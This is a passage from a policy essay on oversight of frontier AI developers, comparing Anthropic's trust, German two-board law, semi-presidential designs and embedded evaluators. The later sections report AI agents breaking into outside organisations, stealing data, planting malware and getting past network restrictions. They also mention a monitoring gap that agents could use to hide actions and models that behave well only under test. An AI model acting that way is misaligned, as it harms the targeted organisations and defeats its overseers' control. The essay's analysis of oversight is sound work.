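No public report shows the trustees opposing the rewrite. They may have agreed with it, since a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, or they may have objected in private and lost. The period after April is more informative, because the trust's appointees then had a majority and the company still did not restore the pledge. In October, on thezvi's reading, the offering papers made clear that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The trust did not make the pledge last, whether because the trustees supported the new policy or because they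 wanted to avoid a fight with the founders.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The company had withdrawn a more specific commitment nine months earlier. If it withdrew this one, the trustees' only formal response would again be to change the directors.

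### Two boards in German law

German law requires every stock corporation to have two boards. The management board runs the company, and the supervisory board appoints the managers for up to five years at a time, monitors them and can dismiss them. Nobody may sit on both boards, and the supervisory board may not manage the company. This separation is stricter than in a government where a president and a prime minister share executive power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Daniela Amodei is both Anthropic's president and the chair of its board. German rules would require her to give up one of these posts.

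The supervisors can, however, withhold consent from some decisions. The company's articles or the supervisory board must list the types of decision that need the board's approval, such as large acquisitions. If the board refuses, the managers can appeal to the shareholders, who can overrule it with three quarters of the votes cast. If a German AI company added model releases to the list, its supervisory board could halt them, but its shareholders could overrule the board.

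German managers also have for-cause protection. The supervisory board can dismiss them early only for a serious reason, such as a gross breach of duty or an inability to manage properly. A shareholder vote of no confidence also counts, unless the shareholders' reasons are plainly arbitrary. Such a rule would have made it harder for OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman, but it might also have forced them to assemble a case they could show to others.

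Shareholders elect the supervisors, but staff elect half of them in companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany. The chair breaks ties, and the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides disagree. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so a Delaware law that copied this rule would give its staff half the seats on the second board. Employees know things that outside directors do not, and may hear about a bad test result first. But many own shares that would lose value if the company withheld a major model.

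### The Artificial Intelligence Corporation

Carter would adapt the German system through a new legal category in Delaware, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation". The plan's main parts are separate boards for management and technical oversight, mandatory "development gates" for AI systems, and legally enforceable duties. It responds to what Carter sees as weak accountability between boards and managers, the influence of major funders, and the failure of voluntary safety commitments under commercial pressure.

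Anthropic's finances show how much financial pressure an AI developer can face. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, The Tech Portal reports. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a delayed release, but it can meet the later bills only if it keeps selling better models or raising money. A second board could give release decisions to people whose job was to judge the danger and who did not have to find the money, though it would not reduce the bills.

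A development gate is a point that a project cannot pass without approval. Managers might have to submit test results before a large training run, before internal use of the model, and before its release. A board that lacked information could withhold approval until it received it, whereas under an ordinary veto, work would continue unless the board acted. Where the law placed the gates would matter a great deal, because a gate that applied only to releases would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

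Who sits on the board matters at least as much as these powers. A technical oversight board needs people who can understand evaluations of frontier models, and many such people work for the developers or hope to. If shareholders elected the members, as they do in Germany, Anthropic's founders could choose most or all of them with their 50.1% of the vote. The trust could choose them instead, which would give the trustees influence over a body that can stop a model. A public authority could also appoint some members, but the company would then have less reason to trust them with its secrets.

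Someone must also be able to enforce the duties. Under ordinary company law, only stockholders can sue directors, and stockholders might profit from the very release a duty was meant to prevent. Delaware's attorney general would be better suited to enforce them and already has this role over OpenAI's nonprofit.

The two-board company differs most from Anthropic's trust in who can change the rules. Founders and employees can vote to alter a private arrangement, but only Delaware's legislature could amend the statute. Fan and Nguyen would use company law more modestly, to require AI startups to have a safety committee on their ordinary board. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee of two directors, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A committee is easier to set up than a second board, but its members still sit on the same board as executives.

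### Wirecard and the move to Texas

Germany's own record is a reason for caution. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* had been publishing evidence of false accounting for more than a year. In October 2019 the supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify a large part of the company's claimed profits. The chief executive, Markus Braun, stayed for another seven weeks. The supervisory board had the power to dismiss him and had received a serious warning, but it had spent years relying on accounts that managers supplied.

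An AI developer's second board could have the same problem, since managers decide which tests to run and how to describe the results. German supervisors can inspect the books, demand reports and hire experts, but they have to know what to ask for. After the Wirecard scandal, Germany required listed companies to have audit committees and let committee members, through the chair, get information directly from the heads of relevant departments. An AI oversight board could have a similar right to question the people who test models, or it could have its own internal auditors of the kind Jonas Schuett proposes. Defenders of the two-board system can point out that Wirecard's outside auditor and Germany's financial regulator failed too, and that Enron, the American energy company, hid its debts from a single board.

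Relocation is a harder problem, because the state where an American company is incorporated sets most of the rules for its boards, and the company can reincorporate in another state. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. An AI developer that disliked its oversight board could propose the same step, and at Anthropic the founders would start with a majority of the ordinary votes.

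Delaware could encourage companies to accept the new category, for instance by offering them some protection from lawsuits, but a developer that expected to fail the gates would have the strongest reason to decline. A state could instead impose the duty on every large developer that does business there, wherever it is incorporated, or Congress could impose it nationwide. Either option would make reincorporating elsewhere less useful, but it would turn a reform of Delaware company law into general regulation of AI, which would face much stronger opposition.

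### The trust and the two-board company compared

The second column follows German law and adds Carter's changes where they apply.

| Question | Long-Term Benefit Trust, November 2026 | Two-board company |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer? | The trustees choose new members after consulting Anthropic | Shareholders; in large companies staff elect half |
| Who can remove it? | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | Those who elected a supervisor, with three quarters of the votes cast |
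| Who pays it? | Anthropic supplies resources on request; trustees have no stake in the company | The company, on terms its shareholders approve |
| What can it see? | Information it reasonably requests, with some exceptions, and notice of certain major actions | Managers' reports and the company's books; it can hire experts |
| Can it halt work? | No; it can only elect and remove directors, and needs consent for one of its four seats | It can refuse consent to listed types of decision; Carter would add mandatory gates for AI systems |
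| Who can overrule it? | Founders and employees voting together, on thezvi's reading | Shareholders, with three quarters of the votes cast; under Carter's plan, the legislature could change the gates |

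## Dual-executive and semi-presidential designs

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust both get their authority from the company they oversee, and people inside the company can often change that authority. In a dual executive, two offices share executive power and neither owes its position to the other, so the overseer's authority would come from outside the company. The best-studied version is the semi-presidential system, which dozens of countries use.

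No published proposal appears to apply this model to AI developers by name. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that no single organisation controls frontier AI, and favours several partly independent centres that watch one another, each with a form of leverage the others lack. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) borrows from the separation of powers and federalism, and proposes independent oversight bodies that can subpoena evidence. Both would spread power among many bodies, a looser idea than two executives with defined roles. Karnofsky had spoken with the heads of more than three organisations that were seriously considering unusual forms of governance, but knew of no expert or substantial literature to send them to. The application to AI developers below is therefore original, and is based on comparative politics, the comparison of systems of government.

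### Duverger's definition and the two subtypes

In 1970, the French political scientist Maurice Duverger made "semi-presidential", until then a loose adjective, a category of government. Under his standard definition, published in English in 1980, voters elect a president who has "quite considerable powers", but a prime minister and other ministers also hold executive power and stay in office only while parliament does not oppose them.

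The requirement that the president have considerable power was hard to apply, as the political scientist Robert Elgie explains in *Semi-Presidentialism* (2011). Researchers disagreed about how much power was enough, so they compared different lists of countries. Some definitions also admitted only countries where the president and the prime minister shared power in practice, so it was no surprise that researchers found conflict between the two in semi-presidential countries.

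Elgie's definition relies only on the constitution's text. It requires a directly elected president with a fixed term, and a prime minister and cabinet whom the legislature can dismiss as a group. In December 2010, 52 countries met this definition, ranging from Ireland, where the president is weak, to Russia. Elgie did not expect such a varied group to have any typical outcome.

He relies instead on Shugart and Carey's distinction in *Presidents and Assemblies* (1992). In a premier-presidential system, such as France or Poland, only the legislature can dismiss the prime minister and cabinet. In a president-parliamentary system, such as Russia, Taiwan or Germany's Weimar Republic (1919–33), the president can dismiss them too.

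Shugart and Carey advised constitution writers "to stay away from president-parliamentary designs" because such constitutions leave unclear whether ministers answer to the president or the assembly. Each side's best move is to undo the other's last one, so the two keep appointing and dismissing ministers without reaching a stable outcome.

Elgie explains the difference through incentives. Under premier-presidentialism, the president cannot dismiss a government once it is in office, so he has to bargain with the legislature beforehand to influence it. If he tries to impose a government, the legislature will probably vote it down, and he will take the blame. Under president-parliamentarism, the president can tolerate a government that the legislature supports, knowing that he can dismiss it whenever that suits him. The legislature can likewise tolerate a government that the president supports,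 knowing that it can dismiss it too, so neither side has much reason to make a lasting deal.

Mauritania adopted a president-parliamentary constitution in 2006, and its democracy collapsed in August 2008. Sidi Mohamed Ould Cheikh Abdallahi was elected president in March 2007, and in May 2008 he replaced his prime minister with a close adviser. Legislators proposed a motion of no confidence in July, and the new prime minister resigned, but the president reappointed him at once. On 5 August opponents within the president's party walked out, leaving the government without a majority. The next day the president announced that he was removing several senior generals, and later that morning they arrested him and took power. Mauritania was also poor and ethnically divided, and had a history of coups. Elgie treats the constitution as a partial explanation that best accounts for how and when democracy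 collapsed.

### How long each subtype lasts

Elgie tested the argument on every democratic period he could identify in countries with semi-presidential constitutions. Because scholars disagree about what counts as a democracy, he used five measures. The table shows how many democratic periods ended in collapse, out of the total for each subtype.

| Measure of democracy | President-parliamentary | Premier-presidential |
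|---|---|---|
| Polity score of +1 or more, on a scale from −10 to +10 | 12 of 25 (48%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Polity score of +6 or more | 8 of 19 (42%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Freedom House rating of "free" or "partly free" | 17 of 34 (50%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Freedom House list of electoral democracies | 11 of 19 (58%) | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| ACLP/DD, a yes-or-no classification | 7 of 18 (39%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

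The gap is large on every measure, but a country's subtype does not determine whether its democracy survives. Taiwan and Namibia stayed democratic under president-parliamentary constitutions, while democracy collapsed under premier-presidential ones in Niger in 1996 and Congo-Brazzaville in 1997.

Elgie then estimated how the subtype affected the risk of collapse at any given time, controlling for national income, economic growth, ethnic divisions, the number of parties, colonial history and other factors. On the three measures he used for this test, the risk was about 9, 10 and 12 times as high under president-parliamentary constitutions as under premier-presidential ones. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, because each model had 14 or 15 explanatory variables but only 11 to 15 collapses to explain, and one of the three violated one of the method's statistical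 assumptions.

A leader who already wants to rule alone may choose a president-parliamentary system, so the system itself may not cause democracy to fail. To account for this, Elgie controlled for the winner's share of the vote in the presidential election held around the time the country chose its system, reasoning that a leader who won by a landslide could dictate the constitution. Premier-presidential democracies still had odds of survival 4.6 to 10.7 times as high as president-parliamentary ones, depending on the measure. This check is rough because ambitious leaders do not always win landslides, and the results are imprecise, with one estimate's plausible range running from 1.1 to 24.7.

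2011 data covering up to 173 countries show a similar pattern. Premier-presidential countries scored about as well as parliamentary ones on several indices of democracy, while president-parliamentary countries scored worse than both, and worse than purely presidential ones. The differences were smaller on measures of government performance, such as control of corruption. The two subtypes also differ in presidential power more broadly, which averaged 0.25 in premier-presidential countries and 0.47 in president-parliamentary ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Elgie controlled for presidential power in his models, but a few dozen cases are too few to cleanly separate the effect of the power to dismiss a government from the effects of the other powers that tend to come with it.

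In a separate article, Elgie found the evidence against semi-presidential government as a whole inconclusive. He would not recommend for or against choosing it over a presidential or parliamentary system, but he advised countries that do choose it to adopt the premier-presidential form.

### Rival mandates and French cohabitation

The political scientist Juan Linz made the best-known objection to electing a president and a legislature separately. Both can claim to speak for the people, and when they disagree, neither has to accept the other's claim as stronger. A fixed term makes this worse, because the legislature cannot replace a president who has lost its support. A presidential election also has a single winner, who has little need to share power with the losers. Linz was writing mainly about presidential systems, especially in Latin America, but he thought semi-presidential ones had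 the same faults and also blurred responsibility.

France has tested the objection during three periods of cohabitation, when the president and prime minister came from opposing parties and the president's party was outside the government. These periods ran from March 1986 to May 1988, March 1993 to May 1995, and June 1997 to May 2002, about nine years in all.

The first case began when the right won the parliamentary election of 1986 and the Socialist president, François Mitterrand, appointed his opponent Jacques Chirac as prime minister. Chirac ran domestic policy, while Mitterrand kept a large role in defence and foreign affairs. In July Mitterrand refused to sign a decree that would have allowed the government to sell 65 state-owned companies. Chirac took the measure to parliament, which passed it as an ordinary law within weeks. The refusal delayed the sales and forced an open vote,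 but didn't stop them. Two years later Mitterrand beat Chirac in the presidential election.

Cohabitation worked in France partly because the president and prime minister mostly stayed out of each other's work, and partly because both knew when voters would next choose between them. But few French politicians wanted to prolong it. *Semi-presidential system*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the problem to mismatched terms of seven years for the president and five for the National Assembly. In 2000, France cut the president's term to five years, which brought the two elections closer together and made cohabitation less likely.

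Evidence from other countries is also somewhat reassuring. *Explaining the onset of cohabitation* concludes that cohabitation is probably less of a problem than most scholars had assumed, and Elgie found no statistically clear sign in his survival models that cohabitation shortens the life of a democracy. But his estimates ranged from a slightly lower risk of democracy ending to a risk about seven times as high, so the data are too thin to rule out harm.

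The French constitution does not let the president dismiss the prime minister, but presidents whose own party leads the National Assembly have done so in effect. Michel Rocard, for example, resigned in 1991 because Mitterrand asked him to. The formal rule mattered much less when the president and the majority were allies than when they were opponents. Karnofsky expects the same of company governance. He thinks informal habits can make a structure work quite differently from what its charter describes, though the charter still affects how people use their informal power.

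### Giving the roles to a developer, an overseer and a legislature

In an AI version, the developer's chief executive would have the prime minister's role and run the daily work of hiring staff and training, testing and selling models. The overseer would have the president's role, with a long fixed term and a short list of reserved powers. The legislature would confirm the overseer and could override her. In some versions, it could also remove her.

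Most of the six questions then have simple answers. The head of the national government nominates the overseer, and the legislature confirms her. The legislature funds her office with a single grant that covers her whole term. She has a legal right to see the developer's models, test results and monitoring records. She can halt work in the ways set out below, and the legislature can overrule her by a large enough vote. The remaining question, who can remove her, matters most and has three possible answers.

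Her reserved powers would be these:

- A veto over release, which would stop a model from going on sale or into the hands of outside users.
- An emergency halt, which would stop a training run or a company's internal use of a model for a short period, say 14 days. This would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which a veto over releases would miss.
- A referral, which would send the legislature a question too large for one official, such as whether any company should build a model able to design its own successors.

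These are powers to reject or postpone, in Montesquieu's sense, and keeping the list narrow would partly answer Linz. Shugart and Carey argue that when voters have two agents, the constitution must spell out the powers of each, and a written list would do this for a chief executive and an overseer. It would not remove the rivalry altogether, because each of them could sincerely claim to know better what the public needs. The chief executive can cite the support of shareholders and customers and, at a public benefit corporation, a legal mission to serve the public, while the overseer can cite the law that created her office.

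The mapping also has a gap, because a legislature can dismiss a prime minister but not the head of a private company, whose dismissal remains the board's job. Schneider-Joseph, in an online comment, likens a prime minister to a chief executive under a board. The lesson about dismissal therefore has to be applied to the overseer instead. She has a fixed term and reserved powers like a president, but in some versions others can dismiss her, as they can a prime minister.

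Elgie's evidence is weaker when applied to frontier AI. He measured whether democracies survived, not whether regulators made good decisions, and AI overseers don't face military coups. But the incentive he describes might carry over. If two rivals can each dismiss the same official, they have little reason to settle with each other, and the official must satisfy both.

### Three removal rules

The three versions differ in who can dismiss the overseer before her term ends.

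| Who can remove the overseer | Closest office in government | Whose anger she has to fear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature alone | Prime minister in a premier-presidential system | The majority in the legislature | A head of government who leads the majority may control her through it |
| The legislature or the head of government | Prime minister in a president-parliamentary system | Both | Either can undo the other's choice |
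| Nobody during the term | A president with a fixed term and no impeachment | Nobody until the term ends | A captured or incompetent overseer stays |

The United Kingdom's Comptroller and Auditor General is close to the design in the first row. The removal rule would be harder to copy in the United States, where constitutional law limits Congress's role in removing officers who carry out the law.

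A short calculation shows how far these rules could change an overseer's decisions. The earlier condition for halting a release, *v* > *p* × *L*, took the value of the halt as given. In practice it depends on how likely the overseer thinks it is that the model is dangerous. Call that probability *q*. Suppose that blocking a dangerous model is worth *B* to her and that blocking a safe one costs her *C*, while *p* and *L* are still the chance and the cost of dismissal. She blocks the model if

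*q* × *B* − (1 − *q*) × *C* > *p* × *L*,

which is the same as

*q* > (*C* + *p* × *L*) / (*B* + *C*).

The figures here and in later examples are illustrations, not estimates. Let *B* be 100, *C* be 10 and *L* be 50. An overseer whom nobody can remove has a *p* of zero, so she blocks any model that she thinks has more than a 9% chance of being dangerous. If only the legislature can remove her and *p* is 0.2, the threshold rises to 18%. If the head of government can also remove her and *p* is 0.6, it rises to 36%. She would let a model that she thinks has a 25% chance of being dangerous go on sale only under the last rule.

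Fear of dismissal can also make an overseer too cautious. Suppose that approving a model that turns out to be dangerous would cost her the job with probability *r*. The condition becomes

*q* > (*C* + *p* × *L*) / (*B* + *C* + *r* × *L*).

With *r* at 0.8, the thresholds fall to 13% when the legislature alone can remove her and 27% when the head of government can too. If the legislature would never punish her for blocking but would punish her for a disaster, *p* is zero and the threshold is 7%. This is below the 9% she would choose if she were secure, so she would block some models she believed were worth releasing.

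### One disputed release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. Its own tests put the danger below its limit. The overseer vetoes the release on 25 May because her staff think the model could help people attack power grids. The head of government wants the model on sale because foreign rivals are about to launch their own. The legislature can override a veto with 60% of its votes.

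**If the legislature alone can remove the overseer,** the developer and the head of government both have to persuade legislators. If fewer than 60% agree to override her veto, it stands. But if a simple majority could dismiss her, a group with 55% of the votes could remove her even though it could not override her. Removal should therefore need at least as many votes as an override. The law could also keep her veto in force for a time after she leaves office, so that dismissing her would not immediately lift it. Neither rule helps much if the head of government leads a majority large enough to both override and remove her, in which case this version works much like the next one.

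**If the head of government can also remove her,** he can dismiss her on 26 May and appoint an acting overseer, who lifts the veto the next day. The model goes on sale on 1 June as planned. The legislature can dismiss the acting overseer, but the head of government can appoint another, which leads to the contest that Shugart and Carey described. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, no later overseer can recall the copies. If the overseer had approved the model instead, a legislature worried about it could have dismissed her for that. Because either decision could lead to dismissal, an official in her position may try to avoid deciding anything.

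**If nobody can remove her during the term,** the veto stands unless the legislature reaches the 60% needed to override it. If she is right about the power grids, the veto protects the public as promised. If she is wrong, the developer loses months of sales and may have its next model vetoed too, although the legislature can override her each time. A captured overseer is harder to deal with under this rule, because she approves everything and there is no veto to override. The legislature would have to pass a law to stop a dangerous model, and the model could be released before the law passes.

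Each of these outcomes assumes that the overseer makes a decision. She might instead wait for evidence that the developer is slow to supply, or the post might be empty because the head of government and the legislature cannot agree on a candidate. The law needs a default for when no decision is made. Under American merger control, companies must wait, usually 30 days at first, and can then go ahead if the government has not asked for more information or gone to court. Under American drug law, by contrast, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

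Under the merger rule, a developer would gain from handing over its evidence late and letting the deadline pass. A head of government who disliked oversight could let every model through by leaving the overseer's post empty. Under the drug rule, the developer would have a strong reason to supply evidence quickly, but an overseer could escape blame by never deciding, and a legislature hostile to AI could stop every new release by refusing to confirm an overseer. One compromise would start a 60-day clock only when the developer had supplied everything the law required, and treat silence at the end as a refusal that the developer could challenge in court. A deputy would automatically fill any vacancy.

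An emergency halt needs a different default, because it interrupts work already under way and the overseer may have to order it on little evidence. It could expire after 14 days unless the legislature or a court extended it. That would limit the damage from a false alarm, but the overseer would have only two weeks to find out what had happened, and the developer could use that time to lobby.

### Two keys

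The default also determines how many approvals a model needs. If disagreement between the developer and the overseer blocks release, both must approve, whereas one approval is enough if the model is released despite disagreement.

Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and a two-key rule requires both to approve a model. If their errors are independent, a dangerous model gets past both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A safe model gets both approvals 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the rule wrongly blocks 19% of safe models.

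Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If *ρ* is the correlation between the reviewers' errors, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the chance that both wrongly approve a dangerous model is

0.2² + *ρ* × 0.2 × 0.8.

This gives 12% at *ρ* = 0.5 and 20% at *ρ* = 1, the latter being the same as for one reviewer. The table applies the same method to safe models.

| Rule for release | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
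|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Both must approve, correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Both must approve, identical errors | 20% | 10% |
| One approval is enough, independent errors | 36% | 1% |

When the default favours release, as in the last row, a dangerous model is nine times as likely to be released as when the same two reviewers must both approve.

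Whether to require a second approval depends on how many models are dangerous and how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a single reviewer would release 2 of them and block 9 safe ones. If two independent reviewers with the same error rates must both approve a release, they would release 0.4 dangerous models on average and block 17.1 safe ones. The second approval prevents 1.6 dangerous releases but blocks 8.1 more safe models, so it is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about five times the harm of blocking a safe one. Most people would accept that trade-off for a model that could help disable a power grid, but they might not for one whose worst likely failure is bad legal advice. This is a reason to give the overseer a veto only over the most capable models.

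If the two reviewers' mistakes are correlated, and equally so for both kinds of error, the second reviewer stops fewer dangerous releases and blocks fewer extra safe models, but the ratio stays at about five safe models blocked for each dangerous release stopped. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer stops 0.8 dangerous releases and blocks about 4 extra safe models. The overseer's salary and staff still cost the same and its delays are just as long, so at a high enough correlation a second reviewer is no longer worth paying for.

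Requiring a second approval can also make both reviewers careless, because each expects the other to catch any mistake. If each approved 45% of dangerous models instead of 20%, and their errors were independent, the two together would let about 20% through, no better than one careful reviewer.

Relying on the same evidence is the most likely reason for a developer and an overseer to make the same mistakes. If the developer chooses the tests and the overseer only reads the results, both will miss any danger the tests miss. If a model behaves well only under testing, both will see the same reassuring behavior. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies now grant outsiders access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, and an independent body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what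 a company lets it see. Even with a secure term and a full veto, an overseer in that position might add little to the developer's own judgment. To avoid repeating the developer's mistakes, she would need her own testers and methods, and direct access to the model and the raw records of its behavior.

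## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders some of the direct access that an independent overseer needs. Both agreed to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its staff, systems and records. These evaluators can report what they find but cannot stop a training run or a release. The companies choose the evaluators and host them voluntarily.

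### The break-ins of 2026

The agreements followed a summer in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, broke into other organisations' systems. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. Willison (2026) describes what followed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. On 19 July it discovered an attack on its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two attacks were the same incident.

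OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) report in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations months earlier, stealing data from one and planting malware in another, and that no one detected this at the time.

| Step | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's models and three organisations |
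|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | From April |
| Developer finds out | 19–20 July | July, in a review of old records |
| Developer tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| Pause | Two weeks of some training, announced on 18 August | Several weeks of some riskier training, announced on 31 August |

It is less clear when Anthropic told the three organisations, or when either company told a government. Other admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

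During the July attack, Hugging Face saw the intrusion but could not stop the agents, which OpenAI controlled. OpenAI did not know they were hacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. By the time OpenAI understood what had happened, the attack had been over for a week.

OpenAI acted much faster on 20 September, when it stopped a training run within hours of the model getting past its network restrictions. It then said it would pause other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. In all these cases the developer decided when to pause, what to pause and when to resume.

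Freedman and Hadfield, who support a federal bill to license private verifiers, argue that the public learned of the break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. Hugging Face's own announcement is only a partial exception, because it did not name OpenAI.

An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have missed the attack too, since the company's own staff did. An evaluator could more realistically find weaknesses in the monitoring before an attack. From 21 July to 11 August, two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.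 OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. In March, a METR employee found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring during a similar three-week exercise.

### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's pledge

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of advanced models. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, letting them observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Amodei also wanted them to be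 able to publish key findings "without editorial control", as quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

Both promises went well beyond earlier practice. In June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders more freedom. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they could not examine its response in the following week. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received a more complete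 set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

The monitoring exercise had tighter terms on disclosure. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

After the September pledges, the companies and the evaluators negotiated over who would control publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared evaluators would expose trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions, including control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

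Details of how a company trained a model can be necessary for judging whether the model is safe, but they can also be trade secrets that are valuable to a rival. A company can therefore have a legitimate reason to redact the evidence a reader needs.

### What the companies had set up by December

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues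 who work on the same risks.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level will receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, but its work was still at an early stage in October.

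OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table sets them beside two of Anthropic's evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
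| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
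| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four good choices but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. That last gap matters most for dividing control, because a policy that a company writes for itself offers little protection if nobody outside can tell when the company breaks it. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and says that more will follow. It presents them as part of its commitments under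 the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement in which companies promised outside audits.

It is also unsettled whom the evaluators should report to. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed reporting structure, funding and access as open questions. At Anthropic, METR reports mainly by publishing, which informs everyone at once but may be slow in an emergency.

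METR's arrangement with Anthropic is voluntary, so Anthropic can presumably end it, though Reuters' account of the terms does not cover this. At OpenAI the agreements can expire, as Apollo's team is there for four months and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks.

### The model of bank and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators permanently place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at nuclear power plants are an even closer match, since the commission's rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular plant employees. But a power company cannot choose its inspector or end the inspections after a critical report. The inspector works for the commission, which can order a reactor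 to shut down.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says this kind of oversight is distinctive because governments give supervisors both the power to gather information and considerable discretion over how to use it. Discretion lets a supervisor follow up an odd test result that no rule covers. An inspector who could only check records against a fixed list would struggle with an industry whose risks change every few months.

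Discretion also gives officials real power, sometimes with little accountability. The paper therefore argues for supervision only where no other regulation would achieve the aim, where the aim matters more than the risk of giving officials such discretion, and where supervision could succeed. It concludes that supervision of frontier AI developers meets this test.

The hardest part to establish is whether supervision would succeed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open. The Federal Reserve's examiners had access, legal powers and a secure position that METR lacks. They had seen serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

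Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are confidential by law. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, so other experts can dispute them, and the public can compare them with what the company does next.

### Overseeing the company instead of each model

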